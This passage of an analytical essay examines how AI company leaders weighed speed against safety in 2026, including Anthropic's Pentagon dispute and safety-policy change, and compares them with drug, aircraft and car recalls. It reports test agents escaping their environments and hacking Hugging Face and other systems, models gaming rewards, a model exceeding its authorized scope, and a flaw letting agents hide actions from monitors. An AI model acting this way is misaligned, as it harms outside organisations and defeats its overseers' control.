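Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his decision under each. In August, a federal district court in California ruled that his decision under the first law was unlawful. That law applies only to a supplier with a bad motive, and the court found that Anthropic had no such motive and that the department had punished it for criticizing the government's views on AI.

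On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's decision under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

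The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority needed only to find that Hegseth reasonably feared a refusal during active operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent. The ruling does not ban Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

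On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had not given the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

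The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The other three companies responded differently to the same demand. xAI agreed in February to let the department use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. The company accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but added limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, largely tied to existing law and policy. After criticism from the public and some of OpenAI's own staff, Altman admitted that he had rushed and negotiated stricter wording on the surveillance of Americans. Google reportedly agreed in April to allow use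 of its models for any lawful government purpose, although hundreds of its employees had asked Pichai to refuse classified work, a tactic that had worked in 2018.

The four companies faced the same demand from the same customer within a few months, so their answers are better evidence about their leaders than most public statements are. But some of the difference comes from the companies' business positions. Musk's SpaceX depends heavily on government launch contracts, and Alphabet sells many other services to federal agencies, so a fight with Hegseth could have hurt either company more than it hurt Anthropic.

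OpenAI is a closer match for Anthropic. Both are public benefit corporations with a body meant to protect their mission, and they sell similar products to similar customers, yet only Anthropic refused. Their shared legal form cannot explain the difference, and their markets probably explain little of it. Amodei's convictions are a plausible explanation, but so are those of his six co-founders and his staff, who might have objected if he had agreed.

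Amodei may also have thought that a public refusal would attract customers and recruits. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the department's order, though sales were already rising fast and might have grown more without the dispute. But he knew the deadline and the threat when he refused, and he could not have known how customers would react. Refusing was riskier than publishing his essays, so it is stronger evidence of his priorities, at least on military uses of AI. It is weaker evidence of whether he would give up a lead over rivals for safety, since Hegseth was not asking him to train or release anything faster.

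## How the companies chose between speed and safety in 2026

Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise on February 24, 2026, two days before it refused Hegseth's demand. But it later slowed or stopped parts of its own work in April, August and November, and OpenAI did the same in July and September.

Companies with different leaders and boards therefore faced similar problems within a few months. This makes 2026 a rough natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher put similar subjects under different conditions. It is rough because the companies helped cause their own problems and each could watch what the others did.

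### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop developing and deploying it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote the company's old description of the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

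The promise always allowed exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version went further and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund think many people took the promise to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

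In the new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless. But a strong argument that the most capable models won't cause a catastrophe is now mainly a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic promises to delay its own work in only two situations:

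- It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that the risk is contained. It will then delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

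A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all within weeks of building such a model, and one of the rivals is careless. Anthropic has no lead, so the first condition of its promise isn't met, and the careless rival means the second isn't met either. Anthropic can therefore go ahead without breaking its promise. Race models predict the strongest pressure to cut corners in this case, which corresponds to a high r in the earlier example of a model release.

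Anthropic gave much the same argument for the change, saying that if careful developers stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that the old policy discouraged honesty because declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

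Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A published report describing the risk as unacceptable would attract much less attention if the company carried on. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

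Even so, they came to see the new policy more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an open admission to a promise the company would break or evade through a footnote. But they argued that if only collective action can work, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

Threats from the Defense Department probably had little to do with the policy change. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* connects the two, and the timing has encouraged that explanation, because Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the day the new policy took effect. But the policy does not govern the military uses that Hegseth cared about, and a company giving in to him would more likely have started with what he had asked for.

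Amodei ran Anthropic in both 2023 and 2026, so a change of leader cannot explain the change of policy. His beliefs may have changed, but so had his company's circumstances. In 2023 Anthropic gave up little by making a promise about models that nobody could yet build. By 2026 it expected that keeping the promise might mean stopping while others continued, though it wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen". In the two-company game in Askell and colleagues' paper, an ordinary profit-seeker who no longer trusts a rival to be careful would make the same choice.

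Anthropic's board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's article. Semafor quoted one director's view that a more flexible system was better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison can also support keeping the promise, because Odysseus had himself tied to the mast knowing he would want to steer toward the Sirens once he heard them.

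The directors did gain one power. Normally the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve a risk report, decide whether to go ahead, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the February version, the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous. The new policy makes that excuse available, and the check may depend on the two executives admitting that they are using it. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

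### What stopped after the summer incidents

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that some of their models had also reached other organizations' systems during tests.

Much of what the companies then stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. It can also learn to get rewards by cheating, which developers call reward hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic connected the break-ins to reinforcement learning.

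| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, July | Meta, summer | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the company knew | Staff saw signs in late May; OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20 | Between July 21 and July 30 | Unclear | September 20 |
| How the public learned | Hugging Face reported a break-in on July 16; OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21 | Anthropic disclosed three cases on July 30; a British government body reported another on August 4 | Meta disclosed its case in early August | OpenAI disclosed the incident within days |
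| What the company stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run | Some cybersecurity tests; riskier reinforcement learning | The release of a Muse model, perhaps for other reasons | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models |
| For how long | Two weeks; the largest run until August 28 | Several weeks, with some work still on hold on August 31 | Unclear | 11 days |
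| Stated cost | "Great cost and delays", with no total | No figure | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who decided | Not named | Not named | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates for the company's first incident. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after an outage, security staff closed some of the holes the agents had used and later rebuilt the affected server. The leaders handling that response did not know about the agents' communication, and OpenAI soon restarted the tests. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

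Rosenbacke and colleagues use this two-month gap between the first signs and their proper assessment to argue that companies should measure how long such checks take. The case also allows an unusually close comparison of OpenAI's responses to two alarms, because the company had the same chief executive and board throughout July, and neither Altman's character nor the board's legal powers changed. OpenAI resumed testing within days of the first alarm, but after the second it stopped some of its most important work for weeks. By then the agents had attacked another company, OpenAI's leaders knew far more about what had happened, and Hugging Face had told the public. All three changes came within two weeks, so we can't tell which mattered most.

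OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack a day after discovering it. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in and was presumably looking for the culprit, so the quick disclosure is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done if nobody had noticed the break-in.

Anthropic's disclosure on July 30 is better evidence. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three break-ins. It reached two of the organizations involved, and neither had detected anything. But the company that had helped run the tests knew about the break-ins, so the story might have come out anyway. OpenAI's announcement had also made it less embarrassing for Anthropic to disclose its own. Anthropic had no choice about disclosure in the British case, because the government's AI Security Institute had run the test and reported it.

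According to an account published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Meta disclosed that a model under development had hacked an outside system, and blamed a testing company's mistake in setting up the test. Anthropic also blamed a partner's configuration error for giving its models internet access, but accepted that the models had behaved recklessly once they had it.

OpenAI disclosed a possible danger from one of its models before anyone forced it to. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had concluded only the night before that Astra might be at this level. But critics call warnings that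 a coming product may be too powerful "doom marketing".

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued.

Experts consulted by Fortune (2026) estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing power to investigate the attack. Even the higher figure is less than 0.05 percent of the $40 billion funding round that SoftBank led in 2025. The delays to research probably cost much more. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring, a continuing expense, adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. The company deactivated the research model behind most of the attack (Fortune, 2026), though it had never planned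 to sell that model.

The largest planned training run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began when OpenAI discovered its part in the attack, it lasted 39 days. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level but judged its safeguards sufficient. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release, 27 days after the first warning about the model.

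OpenAI had some evidence for that judgment. It built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the July attack, tried this in 56 percent of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed and ran the test itself after learning exactly how the July attack had worked, so passing it is weaker evidence of safety against dangers that nobody has seen yet.

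A selfish leader would also have paused in July. The agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and reached secret credentials. Another attack on an outside company could have brought lawsuits or new laws. Like the six-week delay in the earlier example, OpenAI's first pause may well have saved the company more than it cost.

How much Anthropic gave up is harder to judge because it published no figures. On August 31, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It had also paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the time it published this, it had resumed most of the training and both kinds of test.

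The same post is more revealing about the months before the incidents. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards. In April, it stopped changing its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month so that staff could rebuild a system that had become too messy to check. The staff found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

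Nobody outside the company was demanding any of this in April, so the spring decisions are better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the August pause. But they also had commercial benefits. Customers don't want a model that cheats, and a thief who copied Anthropic's best model would take its most valuable property. The company also revealed most of these measures only in August, when it needed to show that it had been careful.

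The work still had a large gap. Anthropic's staff had concentrated on training and internal systems and largely overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the break-ins happened. Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of such serious misbehavior.

An experiment supports the decision to pause and repair the training environments. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organizations' systems, while none of the company's publicly available models misbehaved to the same degree. If faulty training environments make models more dangerous, pausing to repair them reduces that danger. However, Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and the model may behave differently outside a simulation.

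### A second pause and two delayed models

OpenAI's second pause began on September 20, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own defenses. The agents found ways to escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet, despite the improvements OpenAI had made in August.

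OpenAI repaired the flaws its agents had found and resumed training on October 1. It announced this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 22, two outside safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had reported further weaknesses from a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every flaw affecting its products' safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI, which wanted to resume training, therefore also decided whether it was safe to do so.

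OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on September 28. OpenAI had praised the original Astra for respecting such limits when preparing it for release. The company therefore appears to have applied a similar standard to both models and held back the one that failed.

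Holding back a nearly finished product usually costs more than pausing an experiment. But Astra had come out less than a month earlier, so OpenAI's customers already had a recent model. The decision would be stronger evidence of restraint if a rival had been about to overtake OpenAI.

Meta also delayed a model. ETV Bharat reported on September 15 that Zuckerberg had cited the delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Because he controls Meta, the delay was probably his own choice, though he may have had commercial reasons. Citing the delay also helped his argument, because a company that voluntarily delays its own models looks less in need of outside limits.

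### The call to slow down together

After the summer incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a system that could slow the development of the most capable AI if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

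Some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer pauses. The letter probably did not prompt OpenAI's first steps, since the company began stopping work as soon as it discovered its part in the attack. But the letter may have affected how long the pauses lasted, or encouraged the companies to announce them.

On September 12, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he argued that the industry must slow the improvement of its most capable systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Altman agreed, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said that the direction was right but the details still needed work.

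The four leaders' commitments differed much more than their words. Amodei and Altman each promised to give embedded evaluators access to their companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Musk's three-word answer contained no commitment, and Hassabis's answer left him free to reject any particular plan. None of the four promised to train more slowly while the others continued. Amodei also accepted that democracies could slow down only so far if they wanted to stay ahead of China, and he thought the stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely.

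Amodei had held this position since February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whatever its rivals did but remained willing to slow down if others did too. Such statements can help sustain a truce in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the September replies did not set an agreed speed, a way to compare progress or a penalty for cheating.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, made a similar complaint about the summer pauses. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A rival cannot plan around a pause it learns about only when the pause is nearly over, which is roughly what happened in August.

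On September 29, Trump signed a White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the Associated Press reported. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Zuckerberg had questioned the need for a slowdown two weeks earlier, so Meta's signature suggests that the accord contains little that companies opposed to a slowdown would mind.

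Amodei's most expensive step, the November delay to pretraining, came after all of this, when nobody had yet built a system for slowing down together. The February version of Anthropic's policy would have required this delay only if the company believed that it had a significant lead or that its most advanced competitors were all being careful. Anthropic may have believed one of these things, but if it didn't, it gave up more than it had promised.

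### Which explanation fits best

These decisions to slow down are a biased sample, because a company that notices a problem and carries on rarely announces it. The table therefore includes two occasions on which OpenAI went ahead:

| Decision | Recent warning | Was the problem public? | Stock listing ahead? | Mission guardian? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes its training environments, April | Yes, inside the company | No | Probably | Yes |
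| OpenAI restarts cybersecurity tests, July | Yes, but leaders did not understand it | No | Reportedly | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training, July–August | Yes | Yes | Reportedly | Yes |
| Anthropic pauses some training, August | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI releases Astra, September | Yes, but OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient | Yes | Reportedly | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | Yes | Not at first | Reportedly | Yes |
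| Meta delays a Muse model | Yes, perhaps unrelated | Yes | No, already listed | No |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Unclear | Yes, general public alarm | No, just listed | Yes |

Exposure to incidents best fits the timing of the slowdowns, almost all of which followed bad news about a company's own models. Such news was not enough by itself, as OpenAI showed when it restarted its tests in July. Leaders also had to understand the problem, which depended on whether the staff who had seen it told them.

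Publicity was not necessary either, since Anthropic's April freeze and OpenAI's September pause both began before the public knew about the problem. But both companies could expect outsiders to find out eventually, especially after July. Publicity may also have lengthened OpenAI's first pause.

Nolan noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares when they paused, and that they were competing to look careful about safety without losing customers to a more capable rival. A coming listing could push a company toward caution or speed, since new investors dislike both accidents and delays. Preparing for a listing cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta slowed down years after its listing and Anthropic slowed down both before and after selling shares.

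The evidence on governance is thin because OpenAI and Anthropic both have a mission guardian. Meta has none and still delayed a model, but one decision whose reasons are uncertain cannot show that governance makes no difference. A better test would need a company without a guardian that had an incident as serious as OpenAI's, and an equally detailed account of how its leaders responded.

Altman and Amodei write very differently about AI, yet both paused some training within weeks of discovering that their models had attacked outsiders. This suggests that the situation mattered more than who was in charge. Amodei looks more distinctive in the steps he took when his own company had no fresh public scandal, such as the April freeze, the September essay and the November delay. His beliefs could explain these steps, but so could his co-founders' views or Anthropic's need to keep the reputation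 for caution that sets it apart from OpenAI.

The two companies' summer pauses should also count as only slightly more evidence than one pause would, because they weren't independent. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's investigation, staff at both companies signed the same letter, and both companies faced the same politicians and potential investors.

No leader had yet accepted a delay long enough to lose his company's place among the front-runners. The pauses with known lengths ran from 11 days to about six weeks, and the companies continued other research and kept serving customers during them. A company could probably take such a break without falling a whole generation behind.

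There is no clear case of a board or committee changing any of these decisions. In their August posts, OpenAI and Anthropic did not name anyone who had ordered a pause, and Anthropic credited its security team with starting the company-wide effort in April. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had the power to halt Astra, which came out on September 3. The committee may have insisted on stronger safeguards before the release, or Altman may have added them because he expected it to ask. The only known board vote on these decisions came in February, when Anthropic's directors unanimously agreed with the chief executive to withdraw the company's promise.

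## The same choices in other hazardous industries

In 2026, AI leaders slowed down mostly after bad news about their own models. Executives at drug, aircraft and car companies also have to decide when to stop selling a product that may be dangerous, and investigators have reconstructed several of those decisions in detail.

| | Johnson & Johnson, 1982 | Merck, 2004 | Boeing, 2018–19 | Cruise, 2023 |
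|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did leaders know? | Someone had poisoned Tylenol capsules | Vioxx had roughly doubled heart and stroke risks in a trial | The plane's flight software had a safety problem | A driverless car had dragged a pedestrian |
| What did the company give up? | 31 million bottles | A drug with $2.5 billion in annual sales | Little until the grounding, then billions | Its driverless service in every city |
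| Who could force the choice? | The drug regulator, through the courts | The drug regulator, by withdrawing approval | The aviation regulator | State and federal road-safety regulators |
| Before or after exposure? | After, within days | Before the trial results were public, but four years after an earlier warning | After a second crash | After California suspended its permit |

### Tylenol and Vioxx

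On September 30, 1982, Johnson & Johnson's chairman, James Burke, learned that three people in the Chicago area had died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol (Fortune, 2024). Someone had put cyanide in the capsules, and seven people eventually died. The company recalled the affected lot and stopped production, according to EBSCO's *Seven People Die After Taking Cyanide-Laced Tylenol*. It soon extended the recall nationwide, to 31 million bottles with a retail value of more than $100 million, according to Retro Report.

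No regulator ordered the national recall. Burke said that federal officials had at first advised against it, partly because it might encourage the poisoner. But many frightened customers had already stopped buying Tylenol, so the recall cost less in lost sales than the retail value suggests. The poisoner was an outsider, so the company could take charge without admitting fault. In Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022), Alan Hilburg, who advised the company on public relations, gave a practical reason for the recall: the public would judge the company on its response, whatever had caused the deaths.

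Burke credited the company's Credo, a one-page statement from 1943 that puts customers ahead of shareholders. The Credo was still in force in 2009, when the same division found a fault in some packets of Motrin, another painkiller. Instead of announcing a recall, the division hired contractors to buy the packets from shops, posing as ordinary customers. The company had a different chief executive by then, but the circumstances were also different, because the whole country was watching in 1982. The Credo alone did not produce the response that made Burke famous.

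The evidence in Merck's case was more ambiguous at first. In a 2000 trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, those taking its painkiller Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, which would mean Vioxx was harmless. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added a warning to the label in 2002 but left Vioxx on sale. In September 2004, a second trial ruled out Merck's explanation by comparing Vioxx with a placebo. Within about a week of hearing the results, Merck withdrew the drug worldwide, and its shares fell 27 percent in a day.

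Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company could have kept selling Vioxx with a stronger warning. He was probably right, since an FDA advisory panel later voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return to the market. The withdrawal was therefore a fairly costly signal, and Merck withdrew the drug before the public had seen the clinical trial results. However, juries would probably have punished a company that kept selling the drug after such results. Merck paid $4.85 billion in 2007 to settle most of the lawsuits over its earlier sales.

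Gilmartin told a Senate committee that his wife had taken Vioxx until the day Merck withdrew it. He evidently believed the reassuring explanation of the safety evidence, and Merck kept selling the drug for four years because of it. AI leaders will face similarly ambiguous evidence if a test result could mean either that a model is dangerous or that the test is faulty, and even sincere leaders can prefer the interpretation that costs their company less.

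### Waiting for the regulator

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports.

A month after the first crash, Boeing told the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Boeing had already identified the software as a safety issue and begun redesigning it. Boeing paid $200 million and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

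The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to ground the 737 MAX. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix the plane might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it fly while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only on March 13, 2019, after China and many other countries had. Congressional investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). A regulator with full legal power may therefore have little effect if it depends on the company for information and shares its wish to keep operating.

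Boeing had no controlling founder, and most of its directors were independent. Shareholders sued the directors for neglecting safety, alleging that no board committee had been responsible for it. In 2021 a Delaware judge, who had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, let the suit proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million. Delaware law requires even an ordinary board to make a good-faith effort to learn about the dangers most central to its business. This duty would also constrain the directors of an AI company, apart from any mission in its charter.

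Investigators could determine almost to the hour when the leaders of Cruise, a robotaxi company about 79 percent owned by General Motors (GM), learned what had happened in a San Francisco crash. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her. The vehicle's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the vehicle dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed the aftermath from more than 205,000 documents and 88 interviews, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in full.

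By the morning after the accident, Cruise's leaders knew that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian. That day, employees briefed regulators by trying to play a video of the accident and waiting for questions. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that its vehicle had caused the accident.

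California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. Three days later, the company told the federal regulator that it was pausing driverless operations everywhere and that no new accident had prompted the pause. It then recalled all 950 vehicles. Cruise had known since October 3 that its vehicle had dragged someone, so exposure prompted the pause much more than new information about the danger did. The suspension also mattered far more than any fine. Fortune (2024) reported that one state agency was considering a penalty of up to $1.5 million and that Cruise had offered $75,000.

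Quinn Emanuel, which worked for Cruise and GM, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission does not prove that the law firm was wrong, because a company may admit a charge to avoid a trial, but it is a reason to trust reviews paid for by the company more on dates and documents than on motives. Outsiders have no full report of this kind on Altman's dismissal.

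### Zuckerberg and child safety

Comparing the same leader's decisions in two industries is another way to separate the influence of the person from that of the position. Zuckerberg had run Facebook and Instagram for years before he had to decide whether to release powerful AI models.

In 2019, Instagram executives discussed lifting a ban on photo filters that imitate plastic surgery. The Star's *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026) describes emails in which the policy, communications and well-being teams preferred to keep the ban while they gathered more data on possible harm. Meta also consulted 18 experts, who warned that beauty filters could hurt teenage girls. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg considered a complete ban "paternalistic" and that Meta allowed the filters but did not create or recommend them. He later testified that he had not seen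 "clear evidence that this was going to be harmful".

With the filters, he kept the decision for himself and asked the people who feared harm to prove it first. He also kept the decision for himself when he delayed a Muse model in 2026, but he seems to have accepted a lower standard of proof, if safety was the real reason. Applying different standards could be reasonable, because a dangerous AI model could do more damage than a photo filter.

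Outsiders eventually took part of the child-safety decision away from Zuckerberg. State attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed its apps to be addictive and hidden the harm. On August 10, 2026, Meta lost an attempt to stop the trial, which began on August 18. Eight days later Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing, which spared Zuckerberg from testifying (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). The terms include a two-hour daily limit for users under 18, which only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor with wide access, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

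Meta (2026) put the payment at about $18 billion over ten years. National Law Review's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* explains that the state's lower figure leaves out a separate settlement with Texas. The payment averages $1.8 billion a year, about 3 percent of Meta's 2024 profit. According to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*, the states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Facing that risk, almost any chief executive would have been tempted to settle.

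The terms involving Meta's rivals offer the most useful comparison with AI. About $5.3 billion of the payment falls due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Meta's own daily limit would then drop from two hours to one. Its stated reason was that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, so a leader does not need unusual beliefs about AI to make this argument. Meta's offer to pay more also carries little risk if its rivals are unlikely to agree to pay that much.

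### Musk and Tesla's regulators

At Tesla, Musk has had disputes with two federal agencies that have very different powers. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can only make recommendations. In 2017 it asked Tesla and five other carmakers to keep drivers from using driver-assistance systems on roads the systems weren't designed for. By early 2020 the other five had replied, but Tesla had not.

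The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order recalls. In February 2023, at the agency's request, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars whose "Full Self-Driving" software could break traffic laws. That December it recalled more than two million to improve how Autopilot checks that drivers are paying attention. Tesla disputed the agency's analysis both times, and Musk objected to calling a software update a recall, but the company complied. Musk ran Tesla throughout, so the agencies' powers explain the difference better than his character does. The updates were also cheap, because Tesla could send them to the cars remotely.

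Musk wrote in 2016 that delaying partial self-driving for fear of bad press or lawsuits would be morally wrong, because he expected the technology to save lives. Like Amodei, who worried about less careful rivals, Musk saw the public good as a reason to go faster.

Musk has asked for AI regulation since 2014, before he had founded an AI company. In 2024 he supported a California bill that would have required precautions against catastrophic harm from the largest models. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. By then Musk owned xAI, which trailed OpenAI and could have gained from a law that slowed the leaders, but commercial interest is a harder explanation for his 2014 request. In July 2025, however, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, and published one only the following month. Musk talks about AI regulation very differently from car regulation, but his companies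 have treated voluntary safety requests similarly in both fields.

Elon Musk has resisted regulators both at SpaceX, which he controls, and at Tesla, where he has never held a majority of the votes, so his resistance does not depend on majority control. Boeing and Merck, neither of which had a founder in charge, also waited for stronger evidence or outside pressure before acting. Founder control may make it easier to ignore critics, but ordinary boards can ignore them too.

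### Asking for limits on a whole industry

AI leaders look more unusual when they say their own technology could cause a catastrophe and ask governments to restrain everyone who builds it. The closest precedent is from July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease, although no accident had happened. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

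The scientists paused for about seven months before anyone had written a rule. That was much longer than the AI companies' known pauses in 2026, but the scientists had less to lose. Most worked at universities, sold nothing and mainly risked someone else making a discovery first. Their main American funder, the National Institutes of Health, could also withhold grants to enforce the precautions it published in 1976. AI companies have customers and shareholders, and they have no common funder.

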